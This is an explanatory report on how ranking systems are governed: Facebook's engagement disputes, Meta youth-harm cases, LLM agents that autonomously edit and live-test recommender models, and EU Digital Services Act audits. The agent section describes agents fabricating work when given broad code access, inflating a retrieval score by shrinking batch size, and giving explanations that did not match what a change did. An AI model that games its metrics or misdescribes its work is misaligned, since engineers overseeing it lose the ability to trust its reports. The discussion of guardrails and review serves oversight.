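The company also argued that it was not the source of the anger. Its spokesman Andy Stone said that a ranking change had not caused the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades. Two months before the disclosures, Facebook's *Extremism is bad for our business* (2021) made a similar point, noting that posts about soccer increase before a World Cup without any change to the algorithm. Both points are reasonable, but they don't rule out the narrower claim Facebook's researchers had made, that the ranking rewarded anger and that publishers and parties were producing more of it as a result.

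Facebook eventually adopted part of what its staff had asked for. In August 2021, nearly a year and a half after Stepanov's meeting with Zuckerberg, it announced that it was expanding tests that put less emphasis on how likely people were to comment on or share political content. Backstrom said the company had decided that, for sensitive topics such as politics, the downsides of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits.

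The documents are an incomplete record because Haugen chose what to copy, and a collection about problems will contain few of the proposals that Facebook approved without argument. They show that executives sometimes refused safety teams' proposals, and on what terms, but not how often executives sided with those teams.

### The youth-harm cases

Lawsuits over harm to young people have since revealed more internal documents from Meta (the company's name since late 2021). Most concern product features rather than ranking, but some describe a similar choice between safety and growth.

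The clearest example is the decision about whether to make teenagers' Instagram accounts private by default, so that strangers could not easily contact them. In 2020, Instagram's growth team estimated that the change would lose the company 1.5 million monthly teenage users a year, according to a summary of the court papers by the campaign group Tech Oversight (2025). The Western Journal, relaying a report in Time magazine, quotes an employee's warning of a "potentially untenable problem with engagement and growth". The plaintiffs say the setting would have prevented 5.4 million unwanted interactions a day. If both estimates are right, it would have prevented roughly 1,300 unwanted interactions in a year for each teenage user Instagram lost.

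These figures come from a partly unsealed brief by the plaintiffs, according to KOAA's *Unsealed court docs allege Meta knew for years about harms*, so Meta's opponents selected the quotations. Meta's *Beyond the Headlines* (2026) gives a different impression of the delay. According to that account, the company announced private accounts by default for new US users under 16 in 2021 and launched Teen Accounts with further protections in 2024. Meta therefore adopted part of the change about a year after the growth team's estimate. A document from the federal case, published by the California Attorney General (2026), helps explain the pressure. It cites an email in which Meta's finance chief asked for updates on goals for teenagers, including a target of millions of teenage users.

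In a 2020 study called Project Mercury, Meta's scientists and the survey firm Nielsen examined what happened when people stopped using Facebook. After a week, participants reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Court filings described by Carrier Management (2025) allege that Meta then called off further work and did not publish the result. The participants knew they had left Facebook, so their expectations may have influenced their answers, and a week is a short period. These limitations were good reasons to run a better study. If the allegation is correct, Meta lost the chance to learn whether the effect was real. In the dispute over MSI, by contrast, its researchers could keep collecting evidence.

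A metric can also make a safety feature look more effective than it is. In December 2021, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, wrote in a Meta post that more than 90% of teenagers who set reminders to take breaks kept them on. Under questioning, he later admitted that Meta had not disclosed how few teenagers set them, SBS reported. Only 1% or 2% of accounts used the feature. Mosseri called the rate disappointing and said Instagram later turned the safety features on by default.

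Courts have begun to impose costs for these decisions. A Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for harming the mental health of a young woman who said she became addicted to their platforms as a child. A judge refused to overturn the $6 million verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Meta filed a notice of appeal in July 2026, challenging the jury's finding that it had designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being (Jamaica Gleaner's *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026)).

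New Mexico won two cases against Meta. In the first, about child safety, a jury set a penalty of $375 million, and in August 2026 a judge upheld it and ordered Meta to pay another $567 million into a fund for young people. In the second, jurors found that 26 of 29 public statements by Facebook and its executives were willfully deceptive (Hendrix, 2026, *Eight Years On, Cambridge Analytica Scandal Catches Up With Meta*). Nine concerned the company's response to the Cambridge Analytica data scandal, and others concerned its policies on hate speech, violence and misinformation. The jury rejected some claims about the removal of harmful content (Schuettler, 2026, *New Mexico jury finds Facebook liable for deceiving users about privacy protections*). Meta's lawyers called the state's evidence outdated, and a spokesman said the company had a First Amendment right to manage its platforms as it thought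 best.

AP's *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026) reports that in October a judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion in the second case, or about $570 for each of the 43.9 million violations the jury had counted. The penalty was for what Facebook told the public. The jury did not decide whether executives should have accepted a loss of engagement to make the feed safer.

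A settlement between Meta and 47 states deals more directly with the product. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion, ending a federal trial in California in its second week. It also agreed to a hard cap on children's daily time on Instagram and Facebook, no push notifications during school hours on weekdays, and limits on features such as "like" counts (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). A team at Meta that proposed a daily cap would once have had to show how much it would reduce engagement. Now the company has to adopt one even if engagement falls. However, none of the terms that Ortutay lists changes how the feed weighs a comment or a reshare.

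## Letting AI agents write ranking changes

The Facebook employees who proposed a ranking change could explain what they had written and why. In 2026, several companies reported handing much of this work to LLM agents, which are large language models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. An agent can propose a change, write the code, train the new model and collect the results, so a change may reach launch review without a human author. People still decide what counts as success, but they may be approving changes that no engineer has thought through.

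### YouTube's two loops

*Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how YouTube uses agents built on Google's Gemini models to improve the model that ranks videos on its watch page. The agents work in two loops, because YouTube can score a new model on recorded data within hours but needs days or weeks of live testing to learn how users respond.

The fast loop produces candidates using an agent that runs every five minutes and can propose changes, start training runs or score the results. The agent has three specialised versions, which work on the training algorithm, the structure of the neural network, and the reward, the formula that turns users' actions into the number the model learns to predict. Each version edits about ten lines of a roughly thousand-line model definition. YouTube split the work this way because a single agent with access to all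 the code began to make things up.

The slow loop runs once a day. A second agent uses a shared journal of past experiments to rank the candidates and picks the best few for live tests. It assigns users to those tests, collects the metrics and ends tests for candidates that drop out of the top group. Its instructions list the north-star metrics in order of importance and set guardrails, such as a limit on how far a particular metric may rise.

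Engineers have two required steps left. They give the fast loop an initial research idea, and they review the metrics at the end.

The main results for the watch page were as follows, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Change | Effect on the metric for all of YouTube | Effect on the metric for the watch page |
|---|---|---|
| Different training algorithm | +0.06% (0.03 to 0.09) | +0.12% (0.05 to 0.19) |
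| New network structure | +0.06% (0.02 to 0.11) | +0.14% (0.08 to 0.21) |
| Refinement of that structure | −0.02% (−0.05 to 0.01) | +0.12% (0.05 to 0.19) |
| Rewritten reward | +0.05% (0.02 to 0.08) | +0.17% (0.13 to 0.22) |
| Retuned reward | +0.05% (0.01 to 0.08) | +0.21% (0.13 to 0.29) |

Two further changes together made training eight times faster without a significant effect on the YouTube-wide metric. On another part of YouTube, a new network structure raised the local metric by 1.10% (0.98% to 1.22%).

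These effects are small, as are those of most changes to a mature ranking system. Wang and colleagues compared them with all launches on the same part of YouTube over the previous six months. On average, the agents' improvements beat 64% of engineers' manual launches on the YouTube-wide metric and 73% on the local one.

That is good evidence that agents can produce changes as valuable as those of engineers, but weaker evidence that their ideas are as good, because the agents ran about 100 experiments a week, compared with one to ten under the manual workflow. The best of 100 results will usually look better than the best of ten, partly through luck. If the intervals in the table come from the same live tests that the agent used to pick its winners, they also overstate the gains somewhat.

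The ideas engineers give an agent at the start may matter a lot. In *AutoRSE*, Tian, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 12 hours to improve each of six recommender models. The agents beat the original model in 35 of 42 combinations of agent and task, but mostly by tuning settings, adjusting the training procedure and averaging several models. They rarely invented a new algorithm, and they did considerably better when the researchers supplied ideas from recent papers or human experts.

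### The rewritten reward

The change to the reward deserves the closest look, because it altered what YouTube's model was trying to predict. The agent searched user logs for signals that might reflect long-term satisfaction, and then added a factor to the existing formula:

old reward = (A + B) × C

new reward = F × (A + B) × C

F = max(m, 1 − max(0, x)/c)

Wang and colleagues do not publish what A, B, C or x measure, or the values of m and c. They say only that the new signal indicates whether the user is actively engaging with content on the site. In the formula, F is 1 when x is zero and shrinks as x grows, until it reaches the minimum m. Suppose x counted the minutes since the user last touched the screen, with c at 60 and m at 0.2. After 30 minutes without a touch, a video would earn half its normal reward, and the model would learn to assign lower values to videos that play when no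 one is watching.

A change like that may well be an improvement, but it is hard to check. YouTube can't compare two rewards by how accurately the model predicts them, because a reward that counts only clicks is easier to predict than one that includes satisfaction. The agent therefore scores rewards with other proxy metrics, such as how closely the model's predictions match long watches. Only the live test measures how the new reward affects the north-star metrics.

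The agent also took two weeks to retune four numbers in the reward, using only live tests. Engineers had spent several months on the same numbers without finding values that improved both the YouTube-wide metric and the local one.

Wang and colleagues write that the agent can "redefine the business logic of success". This overstates its power somewhat, since the north-star metrics still determine which changes are kept. But choosing a reward can also mean choosing between values. Facebook's staff argued for more than a year about how much an angry reaction should count, and some of their arguments had nothing to do with engagement. An agent that searches for whatever raises the north-star metric would settle such a question without anyone debating it, and a reviewer who sees a gain of 0.17% has little reason to raise it.

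### Who controls what

NetEase, a Chinese internet company, gives its agents less authority. *AutoLR* (Zhang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) describes the software NetEase uses to improve recommendations in DASHEN, its app for gaming communities. Agents with different specialities propose changes independently, and other agents look for flaws in the proposals. Ordinary code then makes the binding decisions. It chooses which proposal to test, checks that the edit stays within the files and functions the proposal named, runs the training, extracts the metrics and rejects any candidate that breaches a guardrail.

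AutoLR stops once it has packaged a promising candidate. Engineers choose which packages go into A/B tests, and a full launch requires a launch review. AutoLR completed 1,586 offline evaluations on two of the app's feeds, and nine of its packages have launch reviews that record positive live results. In eight of the nine, the total time people spent on content rose by 1.0% to 1.7%. Zhang and colleagues give no confidence intervals and do not say how many packages failed their live tests, so the reviews show that AutoLR can produce useful changes but not how often.

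In *MLE Agents*, Li, Liang and Raj (2026) describe using agents at Meta to improve a model that ranks the searches suggested to users when they tap the search bar. In each round, the agents wrote about seven changes and trained them in parallel. Over 31 days, they completed 1,097 experiments and accepted 325 changes. In a live test, the final model, which combined many of those changes, raised the number of searches by 0.23%, plus or minus 0.15 percentage points.

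More searches can also mean that people are not finding what they want, as the bug at Bing showed. At Meta, measures of what people did after searching improved too, which makes that explanation less likely. The new model also made the page slower to appear. The agents' objective covered only the quality of predictions, so it did not penalize the delay.

Meta's engineers kept control of that objective, and it needed correcting. In an earlier campaign, the agents had tried to improve the prediction of clicks. They gained credit for obvious cases, in which a user was simply heading for a known page, and their gains did not reliably carry over to live tests. Engineers replaced the objective with a weighted sum:

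L = 0.3 × E(click) + 0.7 × E(downstream)

Each E is a normalized entropy, the error measure Instagram also uses to monitor its models. "Downstream" refers to what users do after the click. Engineers gave downstream behavior more weight because past improvements in predicting it had matched live results more closely. The agents could not have found this problem because they did not run the live tests.

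Kuaishou, the Chinese video app, also lets agents run live tests, but with more restrictions in code than Wang and colleagues describe at YouTube. According to *AgentX* (2026), Kuaishou's agents assign users to experiments and can change only parameters on an approved list. New settings go to a small share of traffic first. In three weeks, 374 ideas produced 10 changes ready for launch.

| Company | Who sets the metrics | What agents may edit | Who starts live tests | Who approves the full launch |
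|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | People set the north-star metrics, but agents can rewrite the reward | About ten lines of one component at a time | An agent | Engineers, after reviewing the metrics |
| NetEase | Engineers | Named files and functions, but not the evaluation code | Engineers | Launch review |
| Meta (search suggestions) | Engineers | The model's code and settings, one change per candidate | Engineers | Engineers |
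| Kuaishou | Each business area sets its own guardrails | In live tests, only approved parameters | An agent | Launch review, with people judging moderate guardrail breaches |

The biggest difference is who starts live tests. YouTube can serve users a model written by an agent before any engineer has looked at it. This saves time, and a live test limits how many people a bad model can affect, but it relies more on guardrails. YouTube's slow-loop agent receives its guardrails as written instructions, which a language model can misapply. Code like NetEase's applies a limit the same way every time, although engineers can still set the limit badly.

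Practice also varies within a company. *Agentic ML Exploration (A-MLE) for Ads Ranking* (Gao, Sunkara and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that work on Meta's advertising models and stop after every stage so that an engineer can approve the work, ask for changes or end the session.

### The KEEP ratchet

Agents that run for weeks build each experiment on the results of earlier ones, so an early mistake can affect later experiments. After each evaluation, AutoLR discards the change, packages it for engineers to consider, or keeps it. Keeping a change adds it to the working model, which then becomes the baseline for all later experiments. AutoLR needs only one run to keep a change, provided the change beats the current baseline by a set threshold without breaching a guardrail.

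Training a model twice in the same way usually produces slightly different scores, so a useless change can pass because its training run was lucky. AutoLR then builds on that change and may later add another lucky one. Zhang and colleagues call this the KEEP ratchet. The record shows steady progress because the software accepts only changes that appear to help.

Suppose agents test 1,000 changes that have no effect, comparing each with a newly measured baseline. The measured differences vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.0005. If the threshold for accepting a change is 0.001, or two standard deviations, about 2.3% of the changes pass by chance, which is about 23. Their apparent gains average 0.0012 each and total about 0.027, although the model is no better than when the agents started. If the changes were slightly harmful, the model could get worse while the agents logged gains,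 as with the small losses that launch reviewers miss.

Some systems keep the lucky score as the mark to beat instead of measuring the baseline again. Google's RecEvolve, tested on a model that retrieves candidates for recommendation, works this way (Pan, Rungta and colleagues, *RecEvolve*, 2026). In the hypothetical case, this would stop the false gains almost at once, because the next useless change would have to score about 0.0022 above the true baseline. But it would also block real improvements. A change worth 0.0015 would have an 84% chance of passing at the start but only about an 8% chance after one lucky acceptance.

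*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) calls this second problem lock-in. Hu and Tang studied language models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept any version that scored better. After the first rewrite, only 4% to 39% of new versions were real improvements, depending on the model and task. The results are consistent with lock-in, but the study did not isolate it as the cause.

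Nobody knows how much of AutoLR's progress was luck. It kept about 70 of the 1,586 changes it evaluated. When Zhang and colleagues replayed the records with a threshold of 0.001, 4.7% of the changes in one feed and 8.5% in the other passed. Both rates are above the 2.3% in the hypothetical case, but NetEase had no usable measurement of its own noise, so the rates don't show how much of the progress was real.

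Because engineers control live tests at NetEase, Zhang and colleagues expect the ratchet mainly to waste experiments. It could also make the system more complicated for no benefit. Each new candidate builds on the working model, so a package with one good change may also contain several useless ones. If the package does well in its live test, all of its changes could go live.

### Repeat runs, measured noise and fresh data

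The remedy that needs the least extra testing is to repeat the comparison for each change that passed. In the hypothetical case, that would take only 23 more comparisons, and on average about half a change would pass again. Some real improvements would fail too. A change worth 0.0015 would pass both comparisons about 71% of the time.

Gao and colleagues found that their agents sometimes promoted a candidate after one run, even when its results varied enough to need a second. Automatic repeat runs reduced the problem. At Pinterest, Hou, Yang and colleagues (*Weight Coding*, 2026) remeasured the larger effects of agents' edits on another day's data. In 23% of cases, an apparent gain became a loss or the reverse.

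A company can also base the threshold on measured noise. AutoLR has an option to set the threshold to a fixed minimum or a multiple of the noise, whichever is higher. With a multiple of three, the threshold in the hypothetical case would rise to 0.0015, and only one or two useless changes in 1,000 would pass. This option was off in the version that Zhang and colleagues examined. They recommend that the software keep no changes until someone has measured the noise.

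In each round, Meta's agents also retrained the existing model, and a change had to beat that run by at least 0.0005, the average difference between repeat runs. This is a lenient threshold. If the average is of the absolute gap between two runs, and the gaps follow a bell curve, a useless change would pass about 21% of the time. At that rate, about 233 of 1,097 useless changes would pass, while Meta's agents accepted 325 changes. All the changes in a round were also compared with the same repeat run, so if that run did badly by chance, several useless changes could pass at once.

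Meta's weighted error fell from 0.6611 to 0.6388 between the original and the final model, a far larger difference than repeat runs usually show, so the final result does not appear to be luck. A company can compare its original and final models this way at the end of any campaign. In the hypothetical case, the comparison would show a gain of about zero instead of 0.027. Li and colleagues accordingly describe the 325 acceptances as decisions about where to search next, and rely on the live test for their main claim.

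Even a direct comparison can mislead if the agents have tuned their changes to the test data. Google hid its covert set from engineers because of the same risk. Pinterest tries to prevent this by dividing its data by day. Agents search for edits on one set of days and use a second set to discard unstable edits. Engineers then use a third set, which plays no part in the search, to decide which of the remaining edits to test live.

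Hu and Tang measured how much reusing test data can inflate results. When their models chose between instructions using the same 16 test questions each time, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than accuracy on new questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Checking the first and latest versions on 64 unused questions removed the bias on average, though a single estimate was still typically off by about 6 points.

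In the experiments, stricter rules for accepting a change did not improve the final results, because they also rejected useful changes. The tasks were sorting questions and bank queries and solving maths problems, so the figures may not carry over to ranking. But they suggest that a company should expect these remedies to make its estimates of progress more accurate, without necessarily improving its results.

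### What reviewers can still see

Wang and colleagues expect engineers to move from writing changes to defining guardrails, ethical constraints and the system's long-term direction. Li and colleagues similarly describe the engineer's new role as "research director". Meta's experience gives this some support, because replacing the agents' objective probably helped more than writing a few extra changes by hand would have.

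Engineers may end up approving changes they know little about beyond the metrics. They will also have more changes to approve. At Kuaishou, each agent produced 1.1 launchable changes a week, nearly 14 times the 0.08 produced by an engineer working in the traditional way.

In one RecEvolve session, the agents cut the batch size used to train a retrieval model from about 8,000 to 1,000. The model learned by picking out the item a user had chosen from the other items in the same batch, so a smaller batch gave it far fewer wrong answers to choose from. Its scores rose as a result, but it had not become better at finding what users wanted. A reviewer who looked only at the scores would have approved the change, but a person noticed the problem and reversed it.

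Pinterest's researchers found a similar weakness while testing their evaluation. An edit that made many items look identical to the model raised its measured accuracy from 0.626 to 0.639, because the scoring rule resolved ties in the model's favour. They changed the rule so ties count against the model.

In both cases, people had to understand how the score worked to see what was wrong with it. Engineers need the same understanding to write good guardrails, and many of them have presumably gained it by building and debugging models. If agents take over that work and engineers are left to write the guardrails, then after a few years fewer of a company's staff may be able to write them well. Guardrails also cover only the harms someone has thought to measure. Meta already had a guardrail for speed, which is how it learned that its new model was slower.

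Reviewers already relied heavily on metrics when people wrote ranking changes, and engineers' explanations of why a neural network had improved were often guesses. Agents can leave better records than people. Meta's software stores the reasoning behind each change, the exact code and the training run that tested it, and engineers can replay the accepted changes one at a time. But few people will read hundreds of entries closely, and an agent's explanation may be wrong even when its change works.

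Kuaishou checks an agent's explanation of a change as well as the result. Before training a new model design, the agent has to state how the change should work and what the training log should show if it does. In one experiment, an agent added a gate, a component that controls how much of a signal passes through a network. Accuracy rose by 0.0003, which would normally have counted as a small success. But the log showed that the gate had stayed almost completely shut. Because it was not working as the agent had described, the software did not record the gain. After a one-line fix, the gate worked and accuracy rose by 0.0022. A reviewer of the second version had evidence of why the model had improved, but not of whether the improvement was good for users.

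## Audits and investigations under the EU's Digital Services Act

Guardrails and launch reviews cover what a company has chosen to measure. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act (DSA) also requires the largest services to let outsiders check their ranking. These services must explain how they rank, assess the harm they might do and pay for a yearly audit. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can investigate them and fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover.

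### What the law requires

The Act's strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) lists services run by companies including Meta, Google, AliExpress and Zalando. In August 2026 the Commission brought ChatGPT under these rules as a search engine, and Reddit and Roblox as platforms. National authorities supervise smaller services, which have fewer duties.

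Six articles matter most for ranking. BDO's *X’s Digital Services Act (DSA) Report*, an accounting firm's audit of X for 2024–25, quotes several of them in full:

| Article | Duty |
|---|---|
| 27 | Explain in plain language which parameters matter most in the ranking and why, and let users switch between ranking options where there are several |
| 34 | Assess systemic risks every year, and before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact on them |
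| 35 | Reduce those risks with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures |
| 37 | Pay for an independent audit at least once a year |
| 38 | Offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling |
| 40 | Give regulators data and explanations, and give approved researchers data |

A systemic risk is a risk to society, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to minors, elections or people's mental well-being. Profiling means using personal data to work out things such as a person's interests. A chronological feed doesn't need profiling, so it is one way to meet Article 38.

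Only Articles 34 and 35 limit what a company may optimize its ranking for, because they require a company that finds its ranking harms people to address the harm. A company could comply with Articles 27 and 38 while promoting posts people will argue about, if it openly explained this and also offered a chronological feed.

The duty to assess a feature before launch resembles a launch review, but it applies only to features likely to have a "critical impact" on risks, a term the law does not define. The duty would also be hard to apply to small losses that add up over many launches. Only the yearly assessment could catch those. In the UK, Ofcom covers smaller changes by asking companies to track illegal content in each live test.

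Under Article 40, regulators can ask a company to explain the design, logic and testing of its recommender systems. Approved researchers can request data to study systemic risks. The company has 15 days to ask for a change to the request if it lacks the data or if sharing it would endanger security or trade secrets. A national regulator then has 15 days to decide.

Article 41 of the DSA also requires a compliance team, separate from operations. Its head reports directly to the board and can warn it about systemic risks, but has no power to stop a launch. Facebook's integrity teams had no guaranteed access to the board when they argued over the ranking.

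### One audit, from criteria to reply

The accounting firm EY audits Google's five designated services (Search, YouTube, Maps, Play and Shopping). Its second audit covered June 2024 to May 2025, and Google responded to it in its *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025).

EY used a 5% threshold to judge compliance with Article 27. A service would fail if the relevant safeguard worked properly for less than 95% of the year, or if more than 5% of cases were wrong. Serious problems that did not show up in these percentages could also count against it.

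EY then checked Google's explanations. Maps has a community feed that ranks posts partly by how recent they are. Google had listed all the main parameters in its terms, but its Transparency Centre referred only to "recommendations based on your preferences and past activities". EY therefore gave Maps the middle of the three possible opinions, "positive with comments", and recommended that Google name "recency" explicitly by the end of 2025.

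A company has one month to adopt an implementation report explaining how it will act on the auditor's recommendations and why it rejects any of them. Google agreed to review and amend the wording. The ranking would stay the same, but Maps users would learn that newer posts rank higher. They would not learn how much recency counts compared with other factors.

In a more important recommendation, EY asked Google to record enough information about the risk assessments of all five services for an auditor to reproduce each risk rating. Otherwise, an auditor can confirm that the company recorded a rating but not that the rating follows from the evidence. EY found that all five services complied with the duty to assess risks in all material respects. Google said it had improved its explanations for the 2025 assessments.

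Across the five services, EY tested 352 obligations and gave 21 negative opinions. Each service still received a negative overall opinion, because EU rules require one if the auditor finds even one obligation unmet. Google objected that this hides how well a service complies, and that a negative opinion may concern only paperwork or a problem the company has already fixed.

Google has a point, because each service had about 70 obligations. If each obligation had an independent 2% chance of a negative opinion, 76% of services would still get at least one and so fail overall (1 − 0.98⁷⁰). A single opinion can also depend on luck. Maps, Play and Shopping failed one obligation because 2 of 30 replies to people who had reported illegal content did not explain how to challenge the decision. If the true error rate had been 3%, well within the threshold, 23% of samples of 30 would still contain at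 least two errors. If it had been 10%, 18% of samples would contain fewer than two, and the service would pass.

### How auditors tested four feeds

Auditors have used very different tests for the same duties. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *From Ambiguity to Accountability* compares the first round of audits, which companies published in late 2024. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers 23 services in the second round. KPMG audits TikTok, so it was partly assessing its own profession.

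| Service | Auditor | Tests of the ranking duties in 2024 | Opinion on the risk duties in 2024 | Overall opinion in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | EY | Questioned managers, read documents and looked at one sample change to the ranking | None on the main duties | None |
| YouTube | EY | Inspected code and compared recommendations before and after changing the user's options | No negative opinion | Negative |
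| TikTok | KPMG | Examined the user's options and determined that they altered the recommendations | None on the main duties | Negative |
| X | FTI Consulting, then BDO | Read public and internal documents, and cut back planned tests because experts were unavailable | Negative on parts of both | Negative |

EY's test at YouTube was the strongest of these, as the Knight-Georgetown Institute also concluded. A company could describe a setting accurately and make it easy to find while a fault stops it from affecting the feed, and only someone who looks at the recommendations would notice. EY seems to have relied on documents and interviews for Facebook in the same year, so the difference can't be explained by one auditor being more skilled than another.

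Even the YouTube test can detect only a fault in a control, by checking whether turning off a user's watch history changes the recommendations. It cannot show whether the ranking has an unintended objective, such as promoting angry videos to people who leave their watch history on.

In the second round of audits, no auditor gave a negative opinion on the ranking duties in Articles 27 and 38. A year earlier, 13% to 25% of opinions had been negative, depending on the duty. Companies had probably improved their explanations, but KPMG found that many still said too little about how they weight parameters. Outsiders need the weights most, as the earlier example with likes and replies showed.

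KPMG also found that no company's internal procedures for recommender systems were good enough for an auditor to rely on them alone. In every case, the auditor had to check at least some of the results directly.

BDO's audit of X shows how little testing a positive opinion can require. To check compliance with Article 27, BDO asked staff about the ranking, read X's public explanation and confirmed that users could switch between the "For You" and "Following" tabs. It concluded that X had explained which criteria matter most and why, but none of the tests it described compared that explanation with what the ranking does. A few months after the audit period, X published code with every weight set to zero, so readers could not make the comparison either.

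BDO also recorded that regulators had not asked X to explain its recommender systems under Article 40, so BDO could check only that X had a procedure for answering such requests.

The third round of risk assessments and audits is now available. Companies publish these documents at the end of each year, according to Scott and Jahangir's *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (2026). Scott and Jahangir's outlet, Tech Policy Press, has collected the documents in a library that AI assistants can search, with citations to the original pages. This should make it easier to see whether tests like the one at YouTube have spread.

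### Who defines the terms

The law does not define important phrases such as "main parameters" and "directly and easily accessible", so companies have supplied their own definitions. TikTok defined main parameters as "broad categories of signals", while Snap, which runs Snapchat, defined them as the primary factors that determine its system's output. TikTok could satisfy its definition by listing user information, content information and interactions, a list that would describe almost any feed.

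Pinterest defined "directly and easily accessible" by describing a pop-up on its home page and the clicks that lead to the setting afterwards. This definition was close to circular, because a company can hardly fail to meet a standard that describes what it has already built.

Holznagel, in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, argues that auditors should interpret the law themselves. Otherwise, they end up checking whether a company complies with its own reading of the law. He found no case in EY's Facebook audit where EY interpreted the DSA or called one of Meta's definitions inadequate. EY's contract with Meta stated that EY would not give legal opinions.

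An audit under the Digital Services Act can miss problems with the options a platform gives its users. Facebook and Instagram offered feeds without profiling, but campaign groups complained that the choice did not last and users had to make it again. EY, which audited both platforms, did not raise this as a problem. Facebook had defined an accessible option as one with "intuitive, reliable, and easy-to-find entry-points", which does not cover whether the app remembers the user's choice.

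The auditors' caution is understandable, since accountants are not judges and two firms might interpret the same phrase differently. EU rules also require companies to give auditors the benchmarks they use. Holznagel accepts that his approach would make audits more subjective, but he thinks the disagreements would be useful because regulators would learn from them where the law needs clarifying. A simpler solution would be for the Commission to define the most important terms. KPMG also sees a need for more guidance, at least on the risk duties.

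Auditors publish many of the companies' definitions, which lets outsiders challenge them. Before the audits, nobody outside TikTok could have known which settings the company counted as ways to influence the ranking.

### What auditors decline to judge

In its YouTube audit, EY said that it gave no assurance on "the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in their audits of TikTok and LinkedIn. EY explained that algorithms may not always work as intended and may repeat the biases of their programmers.

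Holznagel replies that this is a reason to test them. He is right that the disclaimer is hard to reconcile with the purpose of the law, under which auditors are supposed to have the technical skill to examine algorithms and get access to all relevant data. However, the detailed rules require auditors to test algorithms only if they have "reasonable doubts" about compliance. An auditor can satisfy those rules without testing much, though Holznagel thinks published research and whistleblowers' evidence should have raised such doubts.

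An auditor cannot give an opinion on whether a ranking system is "safe" without a standard for how much harm is too much. BDO noted that acceptable measurement methods can give very different results. Auditors have mostly responded by checking whether the company followed a process. At YouTube, EY inspected the scores Google had given each risk and the reasons for them, but it is unclear whether EY questioned the scoring method.

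The largest gaps in the audits are in areas the Commission is already investigating, and they include some of the feeds that regulators worried about most. In the first round, auditors gave no conclusion on the main risk duties for Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and AliExpress. In the second, KPMG counted no conclusion for 17% to 18% of the services that had to assess and reduce systemic risks.

The auditors explain that the Commission may have important evidence they have not seen. In *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, Albert traces the practice to guidance from the European Contact Group, an industry body whose members include EY, KPMG, Deloitte and BDO. He suspects the firms also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them.

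Missing evidence is a reason to limit an opinion, but auditors rarely have everything a regulator might find. They could report what they tested and say that the Commission might know more. Holznagel points out that Article 37 contains no exception for matters under investigation. EY also said that Meta had cooperated fully, so Meta had not prevented EY from doing the work.

### X's new auditor

The Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023, partly over its handling of systemic risks. X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, still gave opinions on matters under investigation. It concluded that X had not complied with parts of Articles 34 and 35, the only negative opinions that any of the first 19 services received on those articles.

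FTI found basic gaps in X's assessment of how its recommender system, moderation and advertising influence systemic risks. X said it had separately assessed the risks from its use of data, but it did not produce that assessment. X's policy was to leave some borderline posts online but reduce their reach. FTI criticized X for treating this policy only as a safeguard, without considering that the posts left online could still do harm.

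X declined to follow the recommendations. It argued that the law was still uncertain, that the Commission was investigating the same questions, and that the Commission's decision might conflict with FTI's view. It then hired BDO for the second audit.

BDO gave no opinion on ten obligations under investigation, including those on assessing and reducing systemic risks. Its opinions on the rest were all positive or positive with comments. BDO said its overall opinion was negative because of the ten gaps and would otherwise have been positive with comments. Readers who see only the word "negative" could easily think BDO was as critical as FTI.

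Albert argues that X had reason to expect BDO to withhold its opinions, because the firm belongs to the industry group that recommends doing so. The timing looks bad for X, but no public evidence shows why the company changed auditors. AliExpress also switched auditors that year. The DSA allows companies to change auditors and bars them from keeping the same one for more than ten consecutive years, because a long relationship can also weaken an auditor's independence.

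Whatever the motive for changing auditors, readers of the second audit cannot tell whether X has fixed the gaps FTI criticized, because the new auditor did not follow up on them. The EU could prevent this by requiring a new auditor to check each of its predecessor's unresolved findings.

FTI was more willing to criticize X, but it cut back its testing of the ranking duties. Albert warns that even a critical audit can focus on documents and procedures and neglect what users experience.

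### TikTok's rabbit holes

On November 6, 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's For You feed breached the DSA by drawing users into "rabbit holes", long runs of similar videos on subjects such as sadness, isolation and body image (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*). Officials said it was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major social media platform's engagement-based recommendations (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*).

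Investigators studied roughly 20,000 videos, along with internal documents and data from TikTok, with help from psychiatrists, psychologists and system-design specialists. They chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, such as those in the "what I eat in a day" trend. This was sensible because TikTok could have blamed its moderators for missing banned videos, while any harm from permitted ones has to come from how often the ranking repeats them.

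One official said the team "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". Investigators could read internal documents and compare what users did with what the feed showed them next, much as the outside researchers did on X. A regulator can therefore find out what a ranking system does to users without understanding every part of it, though it may need to know more to say which part should change.

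The Commission considers that TikTok did not adequately assess how its recommendations may lead people into rabbit holes, as Article 34 requires, and that its safeguards were not effective, as Article 35 requires. TikTok had identified some of these problems in its risk assessments, but in the Commission's view it had not analysed them properly.

*Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines TikTok's 2025 risk assessment. TikTok acknowledged that seeing too much "Concentrated Content" can harm people even if every video is within the rules. But it grouped this risk with overuse, social comparison and dangerous challenges in one broad category, which it rated medium-high before safeguards and medium after them. It did not rate the risk separately for teenagers and adults.

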